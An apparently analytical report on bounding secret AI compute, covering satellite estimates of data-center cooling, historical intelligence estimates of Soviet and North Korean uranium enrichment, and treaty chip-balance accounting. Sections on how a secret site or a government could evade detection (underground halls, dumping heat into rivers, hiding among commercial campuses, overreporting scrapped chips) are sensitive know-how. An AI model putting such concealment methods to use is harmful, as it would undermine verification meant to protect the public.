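The limit leaves out the NSA's other buildings, the data centers of other agencies, the nuclear weapons laboratories and all classified cloud regions. Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts could eventually run about 3 million H100e at 0.44 kilowatts each, including those for unclassified work, but little of that capacity is likely to be ready by the end of 2026. Google's third building at Omaha took about 20 months from foundation to operation, and at that pace a building that Amazon started in January 2026 would open in September 2027. The secret regions that Amazon already runs are a bigger gap in the limit for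 2026, because the formula can't include them without a figure for their power supply.

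## Cooling equipment, heat and satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, because its chips, memory, cables and power supplies move nothing and store almost no energy. If the site can't remove heat as fast as the equipment produces it, the chips slow down to prevent damage and eventually shut off. Cooling capacity therefore limits how many chips a site can run, just as its electricity supply does.

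The last stage of cooling usually happens in outdoor equipment, because the heat has to go into the air. Satellites can photograph this equipment even if the owner publishes nothing. It may also give a tighter limit on compute than the power supply does, since an owner can get a grid connection sized for the finished campus and then install cooling one building at a time.

### From fans to megawatts

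When Epoch AI lacks better records for a site, it estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment. The analyst first identifies the type of equipment in a satellite image. A cooling tower, which cools water by evaporating some of it, has a few fans that can be several meters wide. An air-cooled chiller is a long box with many small fans on top (24 on each unit at OpenAI's Abilene site). Counting the fans on each unit requires sharp images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

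Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The analyst then counts the units and measures their fans and floor area. Epoch has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products, and the model converts those measurements into the heat that each unit can remove. The rest is arithmetic:

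IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is slightly more than 1 because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch then estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, based on which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit for the building states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons a minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies:

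144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures match almost exactly, but the match confirms only the amount of cooling. Epoch's catalog gives each building at its Google Omaha site 79 megawatts of IT power, about 38% of 210.5. Spare towers or towers that serve more than one building could explain the gap. An upper limit based on cooling alone could therefore be more than twice the site's real IT power.

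Epoch could compare the model's predictions with a known cooling capacity in two cases, and they were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, it had only a rougher reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, and the predictions ranged from 77% to 118% of that value. These tests aren't fully independent, because Epoch had adjusted the model to fit the reference data after finding larger errors.

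Epoch thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When the catalog was new, the 80% range was slightly wider, at 66% to 150% of the estimate, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish news report.

If the errors fall equally on both sides, about one site in ten has more than 1.4 times the IT power Epoch estimates. An upper limit needs a wider margin. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity can be up to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. A unit removes more heat when the outside air is colder or the water from the servers is hotter. A cautious analyst would therefore double the model's figure and set the overhead to 1.

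### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch applied the method to one of the largest AI data centers in China, a campus that Huawei is building at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch leaves out one of the campus's three zones because it lacks the cooling that AI work needs. The table follows the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Date | Evidence | IT power in use | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 finished, fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
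| May 2026 | Building 4 finished, fans turning, cars parked in front | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 finished, fans turning | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | Building 2 expected to open | 216 MW | 104,000 |

Epoch could tell from colored smears in the images that the fans were turning. A satellite camera can record each color at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade shows up in a different place in each color. In March 2026, Epoch also saw what looked like water vapor above some of Building 1's towers. Building 4 had its cooling towers by then, but they had no vapor above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch didn't count it yet.

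The last row is based on a local government's announcement that Building 2 had passed a completion filing around September 23. Epoch allowed three more months for Huawei to install the servers.

The campus has more cooling than the table suggests. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its IT power capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts. The catalog's 216 megawatts is almost exactly 76% of that, which is the share of racks the Horinger district reports are in use and which Epoch applies to each building. A best estimate can include that discount, but an upper limit can't, because Huawei could fill the empty racks without changing anything outside the buildings. With the same mix of chips, 286 megawatts would support about 137,000 H100e.

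Epoch compared its cooling estimate with the capacities of the site's substation and backup generators. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report, these are 304 and 230 megawatts respectively. The three figures are within about a third of one another, which is good agreement for a site that nobody at Epoch could inspect.

The number of chips is much less certain than the number of megawatts. Epoch thinks the three buildings in use contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, but it inferred this from Huawei's chip sales, not from the images. Huawei's chips need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. If the campus used the same 286 megawatts to run Nvidia's GB200s, which need 0.83 kilowatts per H100e, it would have 345,000 H100e and look the same from above. Xataka reports that Horinger has only about 7% of the computing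 capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, although it has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power.

Images also can't show who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100e, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A military tenant would be even harder to identify than the company using this campus, which its operator openly advertises for AI.

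New cooling designs may also force Epoch to revise its model. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a September 2026 tour of Galaxy, a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts that has no central chillers. Its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The heat still has to leave the buildings, but an analyst who looked only for rows of chillers would get the wrong answer. Galaxy's first 120 megawatts took less than a year to build, so a year-old image can miss a large data center.

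### What images settled at Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what their owners and local utilities said about them. Its author had also worked on Epoch's catalog, so it isn't an independent check of Epoch's method.

One site is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that construction had begun, and an image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations. What looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. We can't tell from the images whether Khazna meant something else by "steel structures".

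Khazna had first said that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The images made that look impossible, and in April Khazna gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase. Images like these can help set an upper limit for a particular date by showing that a building had no roof then, and so no chips, whatever its owner had announced.

The other site is xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis. The images show three substations. The local utility had published planned capacities for two of them, 8 megawatts and 150 megawatts. The third looked about as big as the 150-megawatt one, which suggested another 150 megawatts. The utility's later statements roughly confirmed this.

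xAI's permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane hired to check the site in 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. An analyst relying on the permits in the spring would have missed more than half of the turbines, a serious error when estimating an upper limit.

Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch's estimates of its power ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure is 300, so the top of the range is two thirds too high. The satellite images didn't show how fast the fans were turning or which chips were inside.

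The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than for tracking activity at a finished site. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about chips and electricity use. Horinger supports part of their argument, since the images gave a reasonable power figure there but the chip count depended on sales data.

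Images taken during construction may show more than images of the finished building. The foundations sometimes reveal where the rows of racks will go, but the roof later hides them. Someone studying an older secret site could therefore look for archived images of its construction.

### What thermal images might add

An ordinary image shows how much cooling a site has, and a thermal image might show how much of it is running. That would help with a best estimate, because sites in Epoch AI's catalog typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to learn whether a data center has started operating and what kind of equipment it has, but nobody outside the government could fly a drone over the NSA's headquarters.

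Satellites don't need permission to pass overhead, but their thermal images are much coarser. HotSat-2, which the commercial operator SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, so one of Google's 5.5-meter fans would be less than two pixels wide. The Federation of American Scientists expects such images to show useful detail but lists them as a subject for future research. There seems to be no published independent test of how accurately a thermal satellite can measure a data center's load.

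Such a measurement may not be precise. A thermal camera records surface temperature, which also depends on sun, wind and roof material. A cooling tower gets rid of most of its heat by evaporating water, so it can release tens of megawatts without becoming very warm.

Thermal images would matter less for an upper limit, even if they worked well. A cold cooling tower shows only that it was idle when the satellite passed, and the owner could switch it on the next day. The images would be more useful for showing that a supposed warehouse gives off heat all year.

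### Finding sites that nobody has declared

An analyst looking for an unknown site must distinguish it from other large buildings, and the cooling equipment is the best clue. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

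The strength of this evidence depends on the number of large sites in the sample, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. A classifier that misses a quarter of such sites would have about a 6% chance of finding all of them if there were 10, and about a 0.02% chance if there were 30. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100e rests on this one analysis.

The sample also contained only data centers that somebody had already found, since Clymer knew their capacities. Success with those is only weak evidence that the method would work on a building whose owner had disguised it. In a search of a whole country, false alarms matter as well as misses. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

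Small sites are harder to recognize because they can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, which assume about one kilowatt per H100e.

| Size | Heat | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, but only 3% of others |
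| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, which have 19% of all floor space |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners on 43% of buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters. Buildings that small rarely have cooling towers, and large towers don't make economic sense below 5 to 10 megawatts, so a row of large towers beside one would look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100e needs only chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100e, everything fits into a 12-meter container, and the outdoor units look like ordinary air conditioning.

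More efficient chips reduce both this signature and the power draw. At 0.44 kilowatts per H100e, a site just below 10 megawatts could run about 23,000 H100e.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten. It thinks finding even very large data centers from scratch may not be feasible, because many of the buildings look too generic. Epoch's experience falls between these two views. After reading that Amazon had buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch found them by looking for cleared land and comparing the new buildings with an Amazon site it knew in Indiana. It found other Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's. In these cases the analysts already had a district to search, and the companies were not trying to hide the sites.

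Epoch's catalog has still grown quickly. It started in November 2025 with 13 US sites that held about 2.5 million H100e, or 15% of the AI compute delivered by then. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It now has 96 sites, but its estimated coverage has risen by only one percentage point since September, so the new entries are barely keeping up with chip deliveries.

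Subtracting the compute in Epoch's catalog from the world total doesn't give a useful limit on secret sites. If chip sales in 2026 stay at their late-2025 level, the world will have about 38 million H100e at the end of the year. At the catalog's current coverage, 21 million of them would be in buildings that Epoch has not examined, but the number could be between 8 million and 27 million because Epoch's coverage estimate is uncertain.

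### How a secret site could defeat the method

Spare cooling units, and cooling for offices or storage, only make the limit too high, just as spare electrical capacity does.

Cooling that the analyst can't see is a more serious problem, because it makes the limit too low. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch's model doesn't cover it. The method therefore fails on an ordinary commercial building, even without any attempt at secrecy. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as AI servers produce more heat in the same space.

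Putting the computers underground hides the building but doesn't remove the heat. Heat spreads only about ten meters through rock in a year, so the rock around a 10-megawatt hall would soon be too hot to help cool it. The operator has to bring the heat to the surface through air shafts or water pipes. An analyst could look for the outlets, although a working mine also needs large fans and shafts.

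Heat is harder to detect when a site releases it into water. A cubic meter of water that warms by 10°C absorbs about 42 megajoules, so a 100-megawatt site would need 2.4 cubic meters a second. A river that flows at 500 cubic meters a second would warm by only about 0.05°C after mixing. The warm patch near the outlet might still show up in a thermal image. If the site is next to a large coal or nuclear power station, the station's heat could mask even that patch, because the station may already release more than a gigawatt into the same water.

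A government may not need to hide the heat if it builds a secret data center among commercial ones. Tan and colleagues cite a local report of 22 data center projects under construction in one industrial zone in Inner Mongolia. A secret data center there could have ordinary cooling towers, generators and parking lots, and its owner would only have to conceal the customer's identity. According to PurePC, commercial developers already use front companies and confidential agreements with cloud providers, so this secrecy would not look suspicious.

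### What images add for the United States

Images can most easily improve the limit for the two known NSA sites, in Utah and at Fort Meade. That limit, about 284,000 H100e, relies on power figures from when the sites were built, so it would be too low if the NSA has since expanded their power supply.

An analyst could check for such an expansion by counting cooling units. At Omaha's 15 megawatts per fan, the Utah site's 65 megawatts would take four or five large fans. If a recent image showed ten fans of that size, the site could remove about 150 megawatts of heat, and the old power figure would no longer be a safe basis for a limit. The NSA's equipment may look quite different from Google's, so it would be better to compare new images of the Utah site with images from soon after it opened. Most of the model's error would then cancel out, because both sets of images would show the same type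 of equipment.

If the cooling had not changed, the analyst would have good reason to keep the limit at 284,000. That wouldn't prove the limit was correct, because the original plant may have had enough spare capacity for a large expansion, or the NSA may have replaced old units with better ones of the same size.

Satellite images are less useful for Amazon's classified regions. Analysts would first have to know where the regions are, and if Amazon uses its standard design for them, the buildings have no outdoor fans to count. Images could at least show how much construction Amazon had finished on the planned 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity by the end of 2026.

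The budget limit allows the government to own up to 5 million H100e, and satellite images can't rule that out. Keeping all of them at sites below 10 megawatts would take about 220 sites, each with its own staff, deliveries and power connection. That would be a strange way to build a computing program, and people would probably notice it on the ground before anyone spotted it from space. But the government could also put the same chips into a few dozen larger buildings that look like any other data center. Satellite images would show the cooling towers on those buildings, but not whose work was being done inside.

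## How earlier estimates of secret programs compared with later evidence

Governments have hidden large industrial programs before, and outsiders have sometimes learned their size afterwards. The CIA estimated Soviet uranium enrichment from electricity, analysts estimated North Korea's from the size and cooling of a building, and the CIA estimated Soviet military spending from weapon counts and prices. The Soviet uranium case has the best later evidence.

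### The power supply in the Urals

Plants make uranium usable in a bomb by enriching it, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% to around 90%. In the 1950s, Soviet plants mainly used gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers many times. The pumps need so much electricity that the CIA treated a plant's output as proportional to the power it consumed.

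*The Decryption of a Picture*, a declassified article by Lowenhaupt, describes how the agency estimated that power. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, showed him a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room of the Urals power grid. The wall had a diagram of the whole network, but censors had taped over the names and meters, and the photograph cut off part of the board.

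Reeves recognized one hydroelectric station because its lines connected as shown in a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. He then worked outward from it for about five months, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returning prisoners of war and visiting delegations, about 25 local photographs, and pictures taken by reconnaissance balloons. A Soviet anniversary book mentioned a 102-mile line that supposedly ran from a northern power station to the city of Sverdlovsk. When Reeves measured off 102 miles, he arrived at the enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, now called Novouralsk.

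In April 1959 he estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and analysts concluded from the pictures that his estimate was about 10% too high, which put the supply at around 900 megawatts, within his stated range. The U-2 figure was also an estimate, because the Americans had no access to the plant's meters. Clouds covered the plutonium site at Kyshtym, so his estimate of 150 megawatts there, plus or minus 30%, went unchecked.

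Reeves also found that an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 megawatts. U-2 flights confirmed his account of its substations, and the complex turned out to make and store nuclear weapons. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, it also enriched uranium until the late 1950s. The CIA could not have determined from the power supply alone which of these activities the site carried out, just as an analyst could not determine from a data center's 100-megawatt supply whether it powered accelerators or storage.

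To hide such sites, the Soviet Union put its main nuclear plants in ten closed cities that did not appear on maps and built some of its plutonium reactors inside a mountain. In 1945 the program's science director, Igor Kurchatov, asked to move the first plutonium site to a lake. Lake water could cool the reactor without cooling towers, whose steam would have revealed the site, especially in winter.

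Bukharin finds that by 1965, despite Soviet secrecy, American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that produced uranium or plutonium for weapons. It may have missed factories and institutes that made non-nuclear parts in ordinary cities, because they looked like any others. A small secret data center is more like those sites than like a 900-megawatt enrichment plant.

### From megawatts to uranium

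The CIA could not use the Soviet plants' power alone to determine how much uranium they made. *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957*, a 1954 CIA report, called the lack of evidence on enrichment capacity one of the most serious gaps in the agency's knowledge of the program. Several Soviet choices fitted the evidence, so the analysts used an average value to calculate the number of bombs. The average was reasonable for a best estimate but could not serve as an upper limit.

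American estimates of the power going into the diffusion plants were reasonably accurate by 1965, according to Bukharin, but estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore their output, were still very uncertain. The CIA would have needed details of the machinery to know the efficiency, and overhead photographs could not show them.

A later study provides a check on some of the output estimates. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) reconstructs the capacity of each Soviet plant from histories of the plants and their equipment. It gives capacity in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, and its totals imply about 211 SWU per kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%.

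The American estimates come from a summary in NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), which gives no error range. They put cumulative Soviet production at the equivalent of 76,000 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium by mid-1961 and projected about 285,000 by mid-1966. The table compares these estimates with a rough calculation from Podvig's figures; the calculation assumes capacity grew steadily between the dates he gives.

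| | Through mid-1961 | Through mid-1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Novouralsk, million SWU | 6.4 | 16.1 |
| Seversk, million SWU | 5.2 | 11.7 |
| Angarsk, million SWU | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| Zelenogorsk, million SWU | 0 | 2.1 |
| *All four plants, million SWU* | *13.0* | *37.8* |
| Equivalent in 90% enriched uranium | 62 tons | 179 tons |
| American estimate | 76 tons | 285 tons |

On these figures, the estimate for 1961 was about 25% too high and the projection for 1966 about 60% too high. The 1961 estimate was good for a program this secret, though its error could be roughly ten percentage points smaller or larger under other assumptions about how the plants ran. Most of the extra error in the 1966 projection probably comes from forecasting five years of construction.

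The same figures show how loose a strict upper limit would have been. In mid-1959 Novouralsk had a capacity of perhaps 1.2 million SWU a year. At 900 megawatts, it would have used about 6,600 kilowatt-hours per SWU, while American diffusion plants in later decades needed roughly 2,500. An analyst setting an upper limit should have assumed the American efficiency, and would have calculated about 2.6 times the plant's real output. That limit would have been valid, with almost all of the excess coming from the assumed efficiency rather than the power figure.

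### The switch to centrifuges

Gas centrifuges would have made even that generous limit too low. They separate uranium by spinning it at high speed and need far less electricity than diffusion. A declassified American document published by the National Security Archive (2022) described a small centrifuge plant that would need only about 3 megawatts, fit in a modest building and be difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country.

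The Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant at Novouralsk in 1957. It was in a building that had housed the first diffusion plant, so U-2 photographs of the site two years later didn't reveal the change. Bukharin says a full-scale plant there was fully running by 1964, while Podvig dates its three phases to between 1964 and 1966.

Bukharin quotes a 1964 intelligence estimate in which American analysts argued that the size of the Soviet diffusion plants made significant production by centrifuge unlikely. An American document from September 1969 still treated Soviet work on centrifuges as speculative, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023).

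Meanwhile, the operators of Novouralsk were replacing diffusion machines with centrifuges in the same buildings. Podvig estimates that the site's capacity rose from about 1.8 million SWU a year in 1962 to 9.5 million in 1979. Some of the growth came from new buildings, which satellites could photograph. But the electricity needed for each SWU fell sharply, so anyone still using the old rate to estimate uranium production from power use would have concluded that production was falling while it rose fivefold.

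Replacing old AI chips in an existing hall has the same effect on a smaller scale. A refit from H100s to GB200s makes an old limit wrong by less than a factor of two. Several refits in a row could add up to an error as large as the one for centrifuges if the analyst kept assuming the original chip.

Outsiders got a much better idea of the Soviet total only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986) tried to estimate both superpowers' stocks from public information in *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*. The United States published how much enrichment work its plants did each year, and from this they calculated that the work done by 1964 was equivalent to 745 tons of weapon-grade uranium, plus or minus 22. For the Soviet Union, they could give a rough upper bound for plutonium but no figure for highly enriched uranium.

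In September 1993, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, confirmed that the 500 tons of highly enriched uranium his country was selling to the United States made up 30% to 40% of its stock, which implies a total of 1,250 to 1,670 tons. According to NUKEM Market Report's *A view from the top* (1993), the best estimates until shortly before had been 500 to 600 tons, less than half that total. Estimates of the Soviet warhead count were closer. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported a peak of 45,000 warheads, 12,000 more than most people had believed.

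Mikhailov was negotiating a sale, so his word alone would be weak evidence, but Podvig's reconstruction supports him. It puts total production for weapons and a few smaller uses at 1,250 tons, plus or minus 120, of which only a small part was gone by 1993.

The missed centrifuges may explain the low estimates. Soviet plants produced roughly 400 million SWU through 1987, about 70% of it with centrifuges. The other 120 million, if all used for weapons, would have made about 570 tons, which is within the range of the old estimates. But the match could be a coincidence, because NUKEM Market Report does not say who made those estimates or how, and Western analysts had by then learned a good deal about Soviet centrifuges.

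### A stated maximum that was too low

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman an upper limit of 20 to 50 Soviet bombs in 1955, based on the uranium the Soviet Union was thought to have. Less than six years later, the CIA projected about 390 bombs by mid-1955 if all of them were of one standard type. The later figure is also an estimate, but it is nearly eight times the top of the 1948 range.

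The 1948 memorandum used American, British and Canadian experience to fill gaps in the evidence, but Soviet practice turned out to be different. By 1954 the CIA believed that the Soviet Union was getting most of its uranium from very poor ore, often containing less than 0.3% uranium oxide, and that only a vast amount of hand sorting could explain the output. East German mines alone had yielded 10,000 to 15,000 tons of uranium by the end of 1953. The 1948 analysts had probably left out ore they thought too poor to be worth mining.

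Their mistake matters for the budget limit on American secret compute, which assumes that intelligence agencies would spend no more than 10% of their money on it. That may be reasonable for a normal agency, but a government that thinks AI will decide its next war might exceed that share by cutting programs that outsiders assume are safe.

Uranium supply later became too large to be a useful limit. By the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had probably obtained around 130,000 tons of recoverable uranium, according to NonPro Archive, more than its plants needed. An upper limit based on ore would then have been valid but far too high, much like an upper limit on chips based on the defense budget.

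### North Korea's centrifuge halls

North Korea shows how unconfirmed sites can affect a total. In November 2010, officials there let Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, see a centrifuge hall at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. They told him it held 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. If reconfigured for weapons, the hall could make up to about 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

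Analysts have since used satellite images to update those numbers. By 2013 the building had roughly doubled in area, which suggested room for about 4,000 centrifuges. In 2021 North Korea removed some of the building's cooling units and built an extension of about 1,000 square meters. Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute estimated that the extension could hold another 1,000 centrifuges.

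These estimates of how many centrifuges would fit have no formal error range, and they depend on how closely Hecker's hosts had packed the machines. The cooling units help show whether the plant is running but not how good the centrifuges are, and a better model could double the output in the same building. No outsider is known to have counted the machines since 2010, so the true error is unknown.

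A suspected second plant matters more than the extension. In 2018, press reports identified a site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, and said American intelligence believed it had about twice Yongbyon's capacity. If so, the country's total was about three times Yongbyon's. Some specialists doubted that Kangson enriched uranium and thought it might make centrifuge parts. In 2024, North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un in a centrifuge hall, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said they were consistent with the layout at Kangson. This made a second plant much more likely but did not provide a reliable count of centrifuges.

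As with Yongbyon, a limit based on the two known NSA sites leaves out any unknown ones. One unknown site of the same size would change the American total more than most corrections to the limit for the known two.

### Soviet military spending

The CIA's best-known error in estimating a secret budget came from the prices it used. U.S. officials did not believe the defense figure the Soviet government published, so the agency made its own estimate. It counted Soviet tanks, missiles, ships and soldiers, estimated what many of them would cost in the United States, and converted the results into rubles. For years the agency estimated that defense took 6% to 8% of Soviet economic output.

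In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending to between 11% and 13% of GNP and roughly doubled its estimate in rubles. The new range did not overlap with the earlier one, so the earlier one had badly understated the uncertainty. The CIA revised its estimates because new evidence showed that weapons cost many more rubles than it had assumed, since Soviet arms factories were less efficient than expected. Its counts of the weapons changed much less.

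The CIA was revising its own estimate. Moscow never released accounts complete enough to settle the true figure, and economists continued to disagree about it after the Soviet Union collapsed. The new estimate is therefore a weaker check on the old one than the U-2 photographs were on Reeves's estimate.

The CIA estimated spending by multiplying a number of weapons by a price, so a price that was too low made its estimate too low. An analyst who estimates AI chips from a budget divides by the price instead, so assuming too high a price would make the upper limit on chips too low.

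American analysts also have an easier conversion because they know both the intelligence budget and the price of chips in dollars. For China, their problem is closer to the one the CIA faced.

### Secret machines and civilian ones

The Soviet Union developed its centrifuges in a secret program, so engineers abroad could not look up their performance. But Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on them, patented the design in the West after his return. According to Bukharin, Soviet officials decided not to protest because doing so would have hinted that they were using the design. American intelligence therefore had a description of a good centrifuge available but still misjudged whether the Soviet Union had built thousands of them.

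Owners buy most of the equipment in a computing hall on the civilian market. Nvidia publishes the speed and power of its chips, so an analyst can find out what the best ones on sale can do and assume that a secret site has them. To do much better than that, an agency would need its own secret chip, and it would have trouble getting the memory and packaging. A surprise as large as the centrifuge is therefore less likely with AI chips, although a custom chip designed for one narrow task might come closer.

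The civilian market also makes the sites harder to pick out, because a secret American data center can stand among commercial ones that look like it. In the Urals, by contrast, Reeves could show that a whole power station existed to supply two nuclear sites, and nothing else in those forests needed that much electricity.

Errors also last longer in uranium estimates than in chip estimates. Uranium-235 decays so slowly that almost everything the Soviet Union enriched in 1965 was still usable in 1993, so every year's undercount stayed in the total. AI chips lose most of their importance within a few years because newer ones are so much more powerful. Missing a secret cluster of 10,000 chips from 2016 would hardly affect an estimate for the end of 2026, but missing one large purchase from the past year could change it substantially.

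## What a treaty verifier could add

A treaty verifier could demand the sales and site records that outside analysts have to guess at, and send inspectors to check them. No agreement on AI gives anyone these rights, so most verification methods are still proposals. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size of a party's computing resources among the claims states might want to verify.

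Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors track chips instead of searching for secret data centers. They argue that secret buildings may be hard to find, but the chips come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors could monitor. Inspectors would keep an account of the chips, much as nuclear inspectors do for uranium and plutonium.

### How a chip balance works

A chip balance is an account in which the chips produced must equal the chips located, scrapped or missing. For one country over one year:

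missing = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrapped − counted

The table works through the formula with invented numbers.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening declaration | 2,000,000 |
| Made in the country | + 600,000 |
| Imported | + 300,000 |
| Exported | − 50,000 |
| Scrapped | − 100,000 |
| *Expected stock* | *2,750,000* |
| Physical count | 2,720,000 |
| *Missing remainder* | *30,000* |

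The account starts with a declaration of every AI chip in the country on an agreed date, listed by owner, model and place. Factories and customs offices then report how many chips the country made, imported and exported during the year. Owners also report transfers within the country, which don't change the national total but which inspectors need to work out which owner is short. At the end of the year, inspectors count the chips at the declared sites and compare the result with the expected stock.

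The 30,000 missing chips might be running in a secret data center, or they might be in a warehouse or a landfill. For an upper limit, the verifier has to assume that the government hid all of them.

A false opening declaration can make the balance useless. If the government omits 200,000 chips from the declaration and inspectors never find them, the expected stock and the physical count are both 200,000 too low, so nothing appears to be missing. The verifier therefore has to check the declaration against chip sales from before the agreement.

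For China, that check would be weak. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100e, but expresses confidence in the figure only to within an order of magnitude. The figure also includes chips abroad that Chinese users access remotely, which a national declaration would probably leave out. Inspectors would have good reason to doubt a declaration of 200,000 H100e, but a declaration of 2 million could omit several hundred thousand without raising suspicion.

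Inspectors also have to count each chip model separately and convert to H100e afterwards. If they checked only the total in H100e, an owner could replace 100 of Nvidia's GB200s with 253 old H100s that it had reported as scrapped. The total would stay the same, and the owner could hide the 100 GB200s.

### Small errors in a large stock

A 1% error on a stock of 20 million chips leaves 200,000 unresolved, and the number grows with the stock.

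| World stock, H100e | Unresolved at 1% error | Error that would leave 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (about the end of 2025) | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| 38 million (end of 2026, if sales stay level) | 380,000 | 0.26% |
| 200 million (ten times the 2025 stock) | 2 million | 0.05% |

Mistakes in a chip count do more harm when they all run in the same direction. Suppose clerks get 1% of 20 million entries wrong. If each mistake is as likely to add a chip as to lose one, most of them cancel, and the total is typically off by only about 450 chips, the square root of 200,000. If every mistake loses a chip, the total is 200,000 too low. Someone hiding chips would try to produce errors that lose chips.

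Overreporting failures would be a good way for owners to hide working chips. If 5% of 20 million chips fail in a year, owners scrap a million. If they all reported 6% instead, they could set aside 200,000 working chips. Inspectors would therefore want to see the dead chips or destroy them themselves.

Whether a gap of 200,000 matters depends on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, about 300 H100e could reach that in 100 days, so a chip balance with a 1% error would be far too imprecise to verify the ban by itself. It would be much better at detecting a project that needed millions of chips.

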